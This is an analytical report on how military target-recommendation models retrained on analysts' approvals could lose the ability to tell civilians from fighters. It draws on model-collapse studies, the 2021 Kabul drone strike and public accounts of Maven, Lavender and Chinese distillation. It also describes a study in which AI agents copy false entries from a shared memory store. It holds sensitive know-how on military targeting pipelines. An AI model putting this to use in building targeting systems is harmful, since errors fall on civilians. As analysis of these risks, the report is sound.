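*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, examined which design choices speed up the decline. It compared two ways to halve the number of false alarms that enter the data. Either clinicians caught half of them at random, or developers raised the threshold until the model made half as many. Roughly equal numbers of wrong labels entered the data at the first update, but the model declined considerably less when clinicians caught the errors. Raising the threshold removes only the errors just above the old one and leaves the most confident errors in place, whereas human corrections reach errors at every score. Analysts' rejections would have the same advantage over a stricter nomination threshold.

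The follow-up also found that large neural networks declined faster than simple models when false alarms were frequent, because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Frequent updates did no measurable extra harm when developers kept all the data, but they did when developers used a sliding window, which drops older records, and the window held only records from after deployment. An armed force that retrains often on recent decisions to keep up with a changing enemy would be using the more dangerous arrangement.

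Methods that search for the wrong labels afterwards did badly. On a credit-risk data set, none found the corrupted labels better than chance. In both papers, the crude remedy of leaving out every patient whom the model had predicted to die worked best. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025), which concerns a model in clinical use, likewise suggests removing outcomes that the model may have influenced.

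That remedy would not work for targeting, where only nominated people have labels and excluding them would leave nothing new to learn from. A medical training set still has labels for everyone the model did not flag, because every patient eventually leaves the hospital alive or dead. The hospital simulations are worse in one way, since the model's error changes the patient's outcome, which then confirms the error. An analyst's mistaken approval changes only the record of who the person was, so someone could in principle still discover the truth.

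### One end state or two

In the invented example, each value of b leads to a single end state. With b at 0.9, the group ends near 0.82 whether the first model scored it at 0.6 or 0.1, provided the model keeps nominating it. Two groups with the same true share of fighters can end up far apart only if analysts defer to the score to different degrees.

That changes if deference depends on the score. Suppose b is 0.1 for scores below 0.5, where analysts check carefully, and 0.9 for scores above 0.5, where the display shows a confident match. A group that starts at 0.4 settles at 0.25, and one that starts at 0.6 settles at 0.82, although the same analysts judged both and the true share is 0.20 in each. The model that always labels the ambiguous women as nurses is an extreme case, because it turns any majority into a unanimous answer.

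In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this split in a different kind of loop, where AI agents write their conclusions into a store and consult it later, so that a false entry can lead to more. They started stores with 90 per cent false records and ran the loop 220 times. Most stores ended either largely clean or almost entirely false. Only 3.6 per cent ended in a middle range that would have held 20.6 per cent if the results had been spread evenly. This happened because the more false records an agent retrieved, the more likely it was to copy a falsehood. With a simulated reader whose copying did not depend on the store's contents, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle range.

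This supports the idea that deference which rises with the evidence of past errors can split outcomes. It does not show that retraining on approvals splits them, and Chen and colleagues explicitly decline to extend their result to repeated retraining. An agent reads a few records at a time, so an unlucky early draw can change the outcome of a whole run. Retraining averages over the entire data set, which mostly removes this randomness, so in an approval loop the split would have to come from the analysts.

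Analysts can also change as the model does. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the work on chosen images to users whose taste drifts towards whatever the model shows them. If the model trains only on their choices, any kind of output can take over completely, and one that starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's output and the users' taste will. If a large enough share of the training data in every round is fixed reference data, the model and its users reach the same end state wherever they start.

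The equivalent in targeting would be an analyst who has approved hundreds of people with prepaid phones and now treats the phone itself as evidence. That analyst would approve more civilians from that group even with the score hidden, so in the example the 0.05 would rise along with the score. The aircraft experiments could not detect this because they lasted minutes. Participants were also told how well the adviser had been tested but never saw a score for the individual aircraft, so the experiments don't show whether analysts' deference rises smoothly with the score or jumps.

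## Which distinctions would erode first

Which distinctions erode first depends mainly on whether developers store the rejected nominations. If they store only approvals, the retrained model will probably first lose the ability to tell real targets from civilian look-alikes. If they also store rejections, and analysts catch most mistakes, the model is more likely to start missing real targets that resemble civilians, such as fighters who live at home and rarely phone one another. The effect on small protected categories, such as medics, aid workers and civil defence crews, is the hardest to predict, because a handful of labels can decide what the model learns about them.

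### Rare cases and borderline cases

Research on model collapse mostly concerns cases that are rare in the data, while warnings about targeting mostly concern people who are hard to tell apart from targets and so score close to the nomination threshold. A group can have either property without the other. A new type of tank is rare in the data, but it resembles other tanks, so a model may score it at 0.99 after a few examples. Migrant workers with prepaid phones can be common in the data and still score around 0.8.

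A model can learn only so much about a rare group from the data it already has, and whether analysts add more depends on where the group falls relative to the threshold.

Protected categories are rare almost everywhere, and some also score close to the threshold. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* points out that aid workers often travel in organised convoys and armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds, communicate heavily and stay in regular contact with armed groups, all of which resembles military activity. Army medics are even harder to distinguish because they wear uniforms and belong to the armed forces, so sometimes only an emblem or a job title separates them from soldiers whom the enemy may lawfully attack. The same article argues that such emblems appear to be missing from the training data of military models, or that the models treat them as background. This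 is an inference, since outsiders cannot inspect the data.

A rare object can also score far above the threshold by mistake. In *Energy Score-based Pseudo-Label Filtering and Adaptive Loss*, a paper on recognising military targets in radar images, Zhang, Luo and Li (2024) warn that neural networks can very confidently misclassify a rare type as a common one. Their example is a score of 0.97 for a case unlike anything in the training data. An ambulance might similarly score 0.97 as an ammunition truck, and an analyst with automation bias would be least likely to question a score that high.

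### Strikes on look-alikes

The best-documented error of this kind is the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians. In U.S. Central Command's (2021) account, its forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike, and a white Toyota Corolla appeared repeatedly in them. That morning, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that they linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. Drones followed it for about eight hours. The men in the car collected bags, unloaded jugs, and visited an office that turned out to belong to an aid organisation. In the afternoon, several men loaded the boot with items "assessed at the time to be explosives". A missile then hit the parked car and killed as many as ten civilians, up to seven of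 them children.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. Investigations by two US newspapers indicated that he had been carrying water (Michigan Public, 2021). The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, told reporters that the military had never tracked the Corolla that the intelligence may have referred to (The Intercept, 2021). He blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021).

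Most of the features in the record were accurate. The car was a white Corolla, it stopped at the suspect compound, and men loaded heavy containers into it. The interpretation was wrong, but the strike seemed to confirm it. The fireball was much larger than the missile alone should have caused, and the military first took this for a secondary explosion. Investigators later concluded that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. The military withdrew its account on 17 September, 19 days after the strike and after the newspapers had published their findings. A retraining loop that collected data before then would have received an approval and an apparent confirmation for a car carrying water.

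The recording also showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but no one noticed the child on the live video, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. Someone who reviewed the footage later could have corrected the record.

In November 2023, an Israeli missile hit a family's car in southern Lebanon after they had loaded it with water jugs, killing a grandmother and three granddaughters. Just Security suggests that software trained to spot car bombs in earlier wars may have nominated the car, but says outsiders cannot know how the target was selected. People can also be misidentified when there is no suspicious cargo. Airwars describes a strike that killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer. A US official later said the military was no longer confident that it had killed a senior al-Qaeda figure.

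No public evidence shows that retraining caused any of these errors. They are relevant because a retrained system learns from human judgements, and the judgement in Kabul was wrong even after eight hours of observation.

### Three groups under four storage rules

The table compares the groups under four ways of storing decisions. The first two columns assume that developers keep the original data. A distinction "sharpens" if the model's errors on the group become rarer with each round, "freezes" if they stay about the same, and "fades" if they become more common. The threshold is fixed, and the training data excludes the people below it.

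| Group | Approvals only | Approvals and rejections | Either, with old data discarded | Either, with independent labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian look-alikes | Fades: wrong approvals stay in the data and correct rejections disappear | Sharpens if analysts catch most mistakes, fades if they mostly copy the score | Fades quickly with approvals only; with rejections, may sharpen and fade by turns | Sharpens if rejections are kept; otherwise needs very many labels |
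| Real targets that resemble civilians | Mostly freezes: nobody reviews them | Freezes, or fades as rejections of look-alikes pull their scores down | Fades: the original data held the only examples | Sharpens only if someone labels people below the threshold |
| Small protected categories | Fades if the model nominates them, because nearly every stored label is wrong; otherwise freezes | Usually sharpens, but a few decisions determine the result | Fades in some rounds by chance, because the data may hold no examples | Sharpens only if someone seeks these people out |

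The effects in the upper two rows partly offset each other. Suppose the model cannot distinguish 50 farm workers from ten fighters who live and travel with them, and gives all 60 a score of 0.85. Flawless analysts approve the ten and reject the 50. If the next model learns these labels exactly, it scores everyone in the group at 0.17, which correctly reflects the share of fighters. But with a threshold of 0.8, all 60 drop off the list, including the ten fighters. Training on approvals alone would keep all 60 on it.

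Discarding old data can erase what a model learned from rejections. Once rejections have pushed a group's score below the threshold, the next round contains no decisions about that group. If developers train only on that round, the new model must score the group by its resemblance to other nominated people, most of whom the analysts approved, so it may well nominate the group again. The loop would repeat the mistake and its correction, putting the same civilians at risk each time. But keeping records from an earlier war can also do harm, for example by preserving a learned association between containers in a car and a bomb.

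Independent labels do not easily make up for lost rejections. After one round of the approvals-only example, the data held 47 people from one group, all labelled "target". Adding independent labels for ten more members of the group, about two of them real targets, would reduce the share labelled "target" to 86 per cent. Getting it below half would take about 80 independent labels in total. If developers had kept the rejections, the share would have been 47 per cent without any independent labels.

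Chance errors can distort the labels for a small category more easily than those for a large one. Suppose the model nominates four rescue workers per round and analysts have a 30 per cent chance of wrongly approving each. At least two of the four labels will be wrong in 35 per cent of rounds. If the analysts judged 100 nominees with the same error rate, at least half of the labels would be wrong in only about one round in 45,000. Keeping five rounds of decisions gives 20 labels for rescue workers and lowers the chance that at least half are wrong to about 5 per cent. Checking a random sample of the population would help little. If 20 of a district's 10,000 people are rescue workers, a sample of 100 people will miss them all 82 per cent of the time.

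### Uneven losses in experiments

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) tested how repeated training affects different groups. In its classifier experiments, the images always came from the same generator, but each round's labels came from the previous classifier. This resembles a targeting loop in which analysts copy the model. The researchers used colour to create a majority and a minority group in each of two sets of digit images, and the classifier had to decide whether each digit was 5 or higher. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15 per cent over 40 rounds. In the harder set, the gap between the two groups' error rates grew by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

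The results on photographs of faces are less informative. In one set, accuracy in predicting gender fell from 57 per cent to chance within ten rounds, but 57 per cent was already close to chance. In another, the first classifier failed because the generator had misrepresented the real data.

In a second set of experiments, the generators also retrained on their own output, and the minority group's share in one set of faces fell to zero. But rarity did not reliably predict which group would lose share. In one set of digits, the images drifted towards something like an 8, which favoured the class of digits from 5 up and left the two colour groups roughly balanced. In the other set, a single combination of group and class came to make up about 60 per cent of each training batch. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to predict which category will dominate.

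Replacing half of the training data with real data greatly slowed the losses. Selecting training batches with equal numbers from each group and class did the same for the digits, but it failed on the more varied set of faces, where the generator produced too few usable images of most racial groups. The researchers also note that reusing the same few minority examples gives them more chances to be mislabelled. Developers who gave extra weight to a handful of decisions about rescue workers would likewise multiply the effect of any wrong ones.

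Uneven losses can appear before any general decline. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), language models trained repeatedly on generated biographies showed growing disparities between demographic groups even as the models' perplexity improved.

### The case that real targets go first

There is good evidence that a retrained model would miss targets before it wrongly included more civilians. In *CReST*, Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021) studied self-training, in which a model labels new examples and then trains on its own labels. They used photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 images of the most common class and 50 of the rarest, and gave the model true labels for a tenth of the photographs.

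The model recognised 98.5 per cent of images from the most common class but only 8.4 per cent from the rarest (its recall). When it did assign an image to the rarest class, it was right 97.7 per cent of the time (its precision). Three other self-training methods also had low recall and high precision on the rarest class.

Real targets are rare in most populations, and make up one person in forty in the invented district. A model that behaved like this one would miss most fighters and rarely misidentify a civilian as one. Zhang and colleagues describe the same tendency in military radar images, where the rare types include valuable targets that are mobile and well camouflaged. Developers who accept only the model's most confident labels discard most of the labels for those types. Fighters who learn which habits the model flags can also change them to move into the region that nobody reviews.

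Medical models retrained on their own reports erred in the same direction. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a model to write reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays, then trained each successor on the same images paired with the previous model's reports. After four rounds, the share of reports that gave false reassurance about a serious condition had risen from 13 to 40 per cent, while invented findings stayed at about 20 per cent. The figures for individual conditions are less reliable, because in one analysis detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82 to 30 per cent, while in another the last model reported them in 95 per cent of all images. The overall shift towards "no acute findings" is still the closest available parallel to missed targets, because the inputs were real and only the labels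 came from the model.

The image experiments are weaker evidence of erosion over several rounds. Wei and colleagues found that ordinary self-training, which adds all of the model's labels to the data, did not improve performance over successive rounds. That suggests the model was bad at the rare class from the start and stayed bad, so in the table's terms its blindness froze.

### When it fails

In both the photographs and the X-rays, the models drifted towards the common answer. For a targeting system, that answer is "not a target" in a population of civilians but "target" in a file of approved nominations. Even if developers store the rejections, nine-tenths of the labels from a round in the invented district are "target". If they train on those labels alone, civilians become the rare class, and a model with low recall for civilians mistakes them for targets. The objection therefore holds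 only as long as the training data contain plenty of correctly labelled civilians.

Having many ordinary civilians in the data does not prevent this erosion, either. Suppose the original data contain thousands of civilians, but only 40 "not a target" examples with the same features as the nominated group in the approvals-only example. A single round of retraining adds 47 "target" labels for that group. The model can then become far too likely to label civilians with those features as targets, even if it still rarely mislabels civilians in general.

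One possible response is to balance the labels. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025), a study of face images, found that selecting equal numbers of each class from the model's own confident labels counteracts the bias towards the majority. For the district, this would mean keeping the 20 rejections and only 20 of the 180 approvals, which would be impossible if nobody had kept the rejections. Half the people in the balanced data would also be labelled as targets, when the true share is one in forty.

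The high precision in the image experiments also depends on the test set, which contained equal numbers of each class, whereas the rarest class made up only 0.4 per cent of the original data. If the mistaken assignments to that class came evenly from the other nine, precision on new images in the original proportions would be about 60 per cent. The model rarely assigned images from the other classes, which correspond to civilians here, to the rarest class, but new data in the original proportions would contain far more of those images.

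The type of model matters too. *DASO* (Oh, Kim and Kweon, 2021) compared a standard classifier with one that labels each image by its similarity to typical examples of each class. The similarity method found more of the rare classes, but its rare-class labels were wrong much more often. Averaged over all ten classes, precision fell from 0.84 to 0.57 while recall rose from 0.68 to 0.74. A targeting system that searches for people who resemble known fighters could behave more like the similarity method. If so, it would start mistaking look-alikes for fighters early, even if the training data contained enough civilians.

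Commanders could also reverse the pattern by seeking out the targets the model misses. Wei and colleagues tried to raise recall by keeping more of the images that the model assigned to rare classes. Moderate rebalancing worked well. With the strongest setting, recall for the rarest class rose from 55 to 71 per cent between the tenth round and the last, but seven of the other nine classes had severe losses. The equivalent in targeting would be lowering the threshold or accepting weaker evidence to collect more "target" labels. The ICRC post on algorithmic bias warns that a system may begin with a modest number of suspects and keep adding people by association.

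Widening the definition of a target would have the same effect without any retraining. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, drawing on press interviews with Israeli sources, reports that officials lowered the bar for counting someone as a Hamas operative, and that Lavender consequently identified civil defence and police workers as members. If those reports are right, a labelling decision removed the protection of a small protected category, which can happen much faster than repeated retraining erodes a distinction. Retraining on approvals made under the wider definition would carry that definition into later models, even if officials had since returned to the narrower one.

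## What is publicly known about retraining in military targeting systems

The United States and Israel have both said publicly that their analysts' work supplies training data for models that help find targets. Chinese military researchers have published papers on training models with the output of other models. Together, these accounts touch on most of the loop from nomination to retraining, but none describes the whole loop for a single system. Neither the United States nor Israel appears to have said whether developers keep the nominations that analysts reject, which largely determines whether a retrained model gets better or worse at recognising civilian look-alikes.

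| System | Known training data or records | Who labels | Pace of updates | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven vision models (US), which find objects in satellite and drone images | Paid labels, and analysts' observations converted to labels | Contractors and analysts | No schedule published | How many labels start from a model's detection |
| Maven Smart System (US), where staff review detections and plan strikes | Damage assessments, probably also users' decisions | Users, who validate detections | 90-day development cycle in 2024 | Whether the decisions return to training |
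| GAMBLER (US), for building vision models in the field | Images from drones and hand-held sensors | Probably the troops | Hours or days for a new model | Whether units retrain the same model repeatedly |
| Unit 8200's search tools (Israel) | Known examples and users' feedback | Analysts, as part of daily work | Results change as users respond | Whether feedback reaches later models |
| Habsora and Lavender (Israel) | Intelligence that analysts have already categorised | Analysts | Lavender "regularly updated" | Whether approvals become labels |
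| Distilled models (China) | Output of larger models | The larger model | No schedule published | Whether anyone checks the labels |

### Maven's vision models

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who could not keep up with drone video. They spent sixteen-hour days watching it, according to *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), which the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer submitted to a House subcommittee in May. Engineers built computer-vision models to find and classify objects in the images and direct analysts to the footage worth watching. The first of these models learned from thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars.

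The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, has run this part of Maven since January 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among the agency's objectives converting analysts' structured observations into labels more effectively, giving models more analyst feedback, and working on synthetic labelling. NGA does not specify what synthetic labelling means. It could mean that a model labels real images, which would remove the analyst from that step, or that developers generate artificial images whose contents they already know.

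A structured observation is a fixed-format record of what an analyst saw, where and when. Its value as a training label depends on why the analyst was looking. An analyst studying a port for other reasons may log a launcher that the model missed, which the next model can learn from, while one following the model's alerts mostly logs what the model has already found. NGA wants its models to send analysts more alerts, so a growing share of the observations probably begins with a model's detection.

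Observations also tend to record objects that are present rather than false detections. If the model reports a launcher and the analyst sees a water tank, the analyst may move on without logging the tank. NGA's analyst feedback may well include such corrections, but the agency does not describe what form the feedback takes.

Analysts cannot review everything the models find. NGA director Whitworth (2025) said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that there are millions of detections a day and that the agency uses AI to help sift them. At thirty seconds each, one million detections would take more than a thousand eight-hour shifts to review. If a second model decides which detections reach an analyst, a case has to get past both models before anyone can label it. Whitworth also said that NGA had begun to train the best industry models on its own reporting. Some of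 those reports presumably rest on Maven's detections, and a reader might be unable to tell from the text which ones do.

How much this matters for civilians depends on what the labels describe. A vision model usually learns labels such as "truck" or "launcher", which a second annotator can check by looking at the picture again, but the picture seldom shows whether the truck's driver is a fighter.

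A 2019 strike in Syria illustrates the difference. US special forces were raiding the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the village of Barisha. Shabibi, drawing on a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then ordered an attack. The strike killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

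Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so storing the label "vehicle" would not have added an error to the next model's training data. Storing the label "target", based on the commander's decision, would have added one if Barakat's account is true, and the military's own finding would not have led anyone to correct it. There is no public evidence that anyone stored either label.

In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*, Whitworth describes NGA's plans for models that would identify not only objects but also anomalies, such as a truck in an unexpected place, and behaviours that the agency wants to prioritise. Labelling suspicious behaviour takes more judgement than labelling trucks, so the labels can carry more of an analyst's mistakes into the next model. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that targeting requires telling combatants from non-combatants,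 and that he looks for several overlapping sources before he trusts an identification. Labels that met that standard would be much safer to train on, as long as the other sources did not start from the model's detection.

### The paid labelling effort

NGA buys labels on a large scale, which is the best public evidence that Maven's loop is not closed. In September 2024 the agency invited bids for Sequoia, a contract to support Maven and other programmes, with a ceiling of $708 million over up to seven years (NGA 2024). It awarded the contract a year later to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*. Defense One's *NGA deepens push into AI with country’s largest data-labeling effort* (2024) cites an estimate that the whole world spent $800 million on data labelling in 2022. Before Sequoia, NGA paid for Maven labels through a contract it awarded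 to Scale AI in July 2024.

Under Taori and Hashimoto's bound, nine human labels for every model label would limit total drift to about 1.1 times the drift from a single round of training. So the paid human labels could keep Maven's vision models close to the truth even if analysts accepted every detection.

That depends on the annotators working independently. Labelling companies often have a model draw provisional boxes for people to correct, and a hurried annotator may accept them unchanged. NGA has not said whether Sequoia works this way or who chooses the images. If the agency sends mainly images in which a model has already found something, the paid labels will reflect that selection.

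This kind of selection does less harm with images than with people, though. If a model finds one launcher in a satellite picture and an annotator then marks every object in it, the annotator will also mark the trucks and launchers the model missed. That can't happen in the invented district, because reviewers who check one nominated person learn nothing about the 9,800 others.

Paid annotators are also poorly placed to correct the errors that matter most for distinction. For example, they could have correctly labelled the white Corolla in Kabul as a car without knowing what was in it.

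### The Maven Smart System

US forces view the vision models' results in the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that combines many kinds of intelligence on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, a detection appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. The user can validate the label, compare the weapons available nearby, order a strike and watch its effect. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, adds that the system can store damage assessments.

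One piece of software therefore handles the model's proposal, the human verdict and the outcome, which is nearly everything a developer would need to build the loop. It has also replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). None of these accounts mentions developers using the stored decisions to train models.

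The division of work may have kept decisions on nominations separate from the vision models. After 2022, according to CSIS, NGA produced those models while the Pentagon's AI office paid for the Smart System's licences and managed its text functions. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered all oversight of the Smart System to move to the AI office. NGA's models cannot learn from the decisions unless NGA gets them back from that office. NGA plans a common platform to manage labels, models and detections for analysts and customers, which would make sharing them easier.

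The archive would be large. Stanley testified that more than 50,000 people use the platform, and that it and a companion data system had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran since February. Many of these were presumably fixed military sites that people had catalogued years before, so strikes on them would be weak evidence of how well the models find new targets. A training set drawn only from strikes would contain no rejected nominations.

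The system probably records some refusals. Probasco reports that army leaders hope for units that can make a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. In exercises, a cell of about 20 people using the system matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people split a thousand decisions an hour equally and each decided alone, they would have 72 seconds for each one. Dismissals made at that pace would produce many hard negatives every hour, though of doubtful quality.

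The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system with its contractors in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Each 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and production covered all the software, from screens to data connections, and Probasco does not report how often anyone retrained a model. If every cycle had included a retrained model, the five rounds in the earlier examples would take fifteen months.

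She does describe one case that comes close. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, consulted the developers, and got a version that worked better across different conditions. Soldiers also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had fallen. This is encouraging, but it depends on users noticing the failure. Poor detection in bad weather is fairly easy to notice when people can see the vehicles that the model misses. Users get no comparable warning when a model mistakes farm workers for fighters, because each wrong nomination looks like a correct one.

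The exercises supply some labels that don't depend on the model or the analyst, because they end with live fire at practice targets and the organisers know what those targets are. But a training range presumably holds few hunters, migrant workers or aid convoys, so these labels would help with tanks much more than with civilians who resemble military targets.

Changing suppliers may also interrupt the loop. ECS Federal, the contractor that managed the project, added and dropped companies, and the programme sometimes gave several companies the same vision task. A new company that trains on its own data does not inherit the old model's mistakes unless it also receives detections that users validated.

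Another firm, MORSE Corporation, tested the system continuously. The firm's results are not public, and no armed force appears to have published a test of a targeting model over several rounds of retraining. Such a test would provide the most direct evidence on whether these models collapse.

### Models that troops build in the field

NGA's GAMBLER system lets units create their own vision models for particular needs, and Whitworth said in 2025 that this takes hours or days instead of months. Another NGA official told Defense One that troops build the models from what they see, largely through drones and hand-held sensors. The system was still in beta testing at that point.

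A unit that retrained its model once a day could complete five rounds of retraining in a working week. The first model would be fairly safe from collapse, because somebody has to label the objects in the footage by hand. The second would be at risk if tired soldiers let the first model label the new footage and only glanced at the results. The data sets are also likely to be small, and a few days of one unit's drone footage might include two ambulances or none.

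Stanley's plans for regional computing centres raise a related problem. The centres would fine-tune models on data from one part of the world, for example to recognise military equipment in the Indo-Pacific or dialects in intercepted calls from the Middle East. Fine-tuning can improve a model on local cases, but the model may get worse at cases missing from the new data. If the regional data came mostly from recent operations, the arrangement would resemble the sliding window that hastened the decline of Adam and colleagues' hospital models. Stanley does not say how often the models would be updated or where the regional labels would come from.

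### Search by example in Unit 8200

The clearest public description of analysts' feedback shaping a model's next recommendations comes from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. *From Traffic Analysis to Artificial Intelligence*, by three of its officers, G., G. and L., explains how the unit's Data Analytics Center moved from hand-written search rules to learning from examples. A user gives the machine some known objects that belong to a terrorist cell, and it recommends others that behaved similarly. The user responds to the recommendations, and the results improve "iteratively". The officers do not define "objects", which might be phones, places or people.

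This is better than the approvals-only loop because the search starts from objects people have already identified, and the feedback presumably includes rejections. But the machine's own recommendations soon make up most of the positive examples. If a user starts with ten known objects and accepts 20 recommendations in each of three passes, 60 of the 70 positive examples come from the machine. A few mistakes among them would lead to more of the same kind.

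If the feedback affects only that user's search, a bad result disappears when the search ends, but if it goes into a model that the whole center uses, the mistake can affect everyone's results. Mistakes can also spread more slowly, because a later user who looks for members of the same cell starts from the objects known at that time, which may include some that an earlier search recommended and an analyst accepted.

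The officers also say that the center's staff spent thousands of hours labelling data, and that the center made labelling part of their daily work because the data kept changing. They compare this with Google's search engine, which learns what a good result is from the choices of millions of users. The comparison also shows a weakness of such data, because users can't choose a result that the engine left out. But the center has specialists who decide which labelled data to collect and who analyse errors, and they could in principle look for cases that the machine never recommends.

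Staff turnover could increase the machine's influence on analysts. G. and colleagues see high turnover as an advantage because young recruits accept new tools more readily, and they describe efforts to build users' confidence in the machine. They also warn that the unit must guard against losing its language skills and its deep understanding of the enemy. Analysts who lack that understanding have less basis for questioning a confident recommendation, so b would rise in the invented approval loop.

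### Lavender and Habsora

Press reports and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disagree about how Israel's best-known targeting tools work. In a statement last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a general-purpose database that cross-references intelligence about members of armed groups in Gaza. It says Habsora suggests physical objects for an analyst to investigate. According to the IDF, the analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also says neither tool can be the sole basis for identifying a target.

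The IDF says it regularly updates Lavender and verifies its data, but does not mention training a model. Updating a database is different from retraining, and on this description no model is trained on approvals. A feedback loop is still possible because the IDF says the tools draw on intelligence that analysts have already assessed and categorised. If an analyst wrongly records a man as a member of Hamas, the database may later link his relatives and the people who call him to a known operative. One false entry could then lead to others, as it did for Chen and colleagues' AI agents.

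The system described in the press is closer to a target-recommendation model. Fortune (2024), summarising an investigation by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reports that developers trained Lavender on data about known operatives, that the training data included civil defence workers, and that the system scored people from 1 to 100. If so, some of the first model's labels were wrong before anyone approved a nomination. No public source shows whether developers added later approvals to the training data or ever trained a second version. Human Rights Watch also reported Israeli use of positive and unlabelled data. The list of known fighters used there could have grown through approvals, but public sources don't show whether it did.

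In a passage of the same investigation that Longreads (2024) reproduces, a source recalls spending about "20 seconds" on each person before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure the person was male. At that pace, one officer could review 10,000 names in about 56 hours. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence.

If developers stored such verdicts, almost every label on a man would repeat the model's own output. The rejections would nearly all concern women, so the next model would learn to score women lower but would learn nothing about how a male farm worker or police officer differs from a fighter. Storing every rejection would therefore hardly help, because the reviewer never checked whether a man was a fighter.

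The IDF denies that its tools select targets autonomously, and its rules require a thorough examination of each suggestion. The source's recollection could still be accurate if officers under pressure did not follow those rules. In both Shabibi's account of Barisha and these reports, outsiders can learn about a decision without learning what label, if any, it produced.

The IDF's sequence of decisions also raises the question of which decision to store as the training label. A commander may refuse to attack a real fighter because the strike would kill too many civilians nearby, or for operational or political reasons. If developers recorded that refusal as "not a target", the next model would learn not to identify fighters who live among civilians. The analyst's judgment of who the person is would be a better label, and developers would have to store it separately from the commander's decision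 about whether to strike.

### Training on other models' output in China

The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The review found that researchers linked to the military widely use distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) trains on the output of a larger one (the teacher). The student's training data is machine-generated, but it comes from a different model, and the process need not be repeated.

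The examples involving American models concern text and code. Researchers in a military intelligence and cyber unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could work inside military networks. A university with close ties to the weapons industry used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate data for a system that classifies social media posts.

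Two other cases are closer to targeting, though Reuters does not identify the teacher model in either. A 2024 paper from the National University of Defense Technology describes a shrunken image model that helps drones navigate and target even when they lose contact. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran distilled target-recognition models on tactical equipment in simulated naval operations.

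A distilled targeting model can inherit errors from its teacher without any analyst in between. How many it inherits depends partly on the form of the labels. Suppose the teacher gives a type of vehicle a 60 per cent chance of being an army truck and a 40 per cent chance of being an ambulance. If the student trains on these probabilities, it can preserve that uncertainty. If it trains only on the likelier answer, it learns to label every such vehicle an army truck, much as every ambiguous woman was labelled a nurse in Taori and Hashimoto's example.

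A model's size also matters, because a small model has fewer parameters for representing rare cases. Trevor Koverko, a co-founder of the data company Sapien, says in the Reuters report that distilled models inherit only selected capabilities. A drone's distilled target recogniser might therefore not inherit the ability to recognise ambulances.

A full loop would need the student's detections to become training data for another model, and Reuters reports no case of that. Drones that work without a link to their operators would also be poor sources of labels, because no analyst can approve or reject what they find at the time. Any footage they brought back would have only the model's own labels until someone reviewed it.

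## How erosion could be detected and corrected

When a target-recommendation model is retrained on its own approved nominations, analysts can approve a larger share of its nominations even as the model gets worse. The approval rate is the easiest way to monitor the model, because analysts produce it in their ordinary work, but it is not a reliable measure of accuracy.

In the approval recurrence, one person in five in the group is a real target, and each new score equals the share of people the analysts last approved. Analysts who rely heavily on the score (b = 0.9) approve 66 per cent of the group in the first round, 78 per cent in the fifth and eventually 82 per cent, while analysts who ignore it (b = 0) approve 23 per cent in every round. A commander who compared two such units by approval rate would conclude that the unit that relied on the score had the better model.

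Comparing the model's scores with the analysts' verdicts doesn't help detect erosion either. The first model scores the group at 0.60. The deferential analysts' verdicts differ from that score by only six points, and the gap disappears over later rounds. The careful analysts' verdicts differ by 37 points, so the comparison makes the loop that is about to correct itself look broken.

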